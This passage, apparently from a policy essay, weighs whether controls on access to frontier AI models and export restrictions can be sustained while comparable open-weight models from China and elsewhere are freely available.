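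*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the June order, arguing that it was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. A complete ban on open-weight models would face the same problem on a larger scale, and Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement one.

The strength of the objection depends on what freely available models can do. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the code in the Amazon report, but Anthropic maintains that the report revealed none of Mythos 5's distinctive abilities. If no freely available model has a dangerous ability, access control can still keep that ability from people as long as the weights stay secret and competitors have not caught up.

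China may also restrict its models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance the two. If it restricted future releases, foreign developers' access controls would matter more for new models, but not for abilities that Qwen3.8 or Kimi K3 already has.
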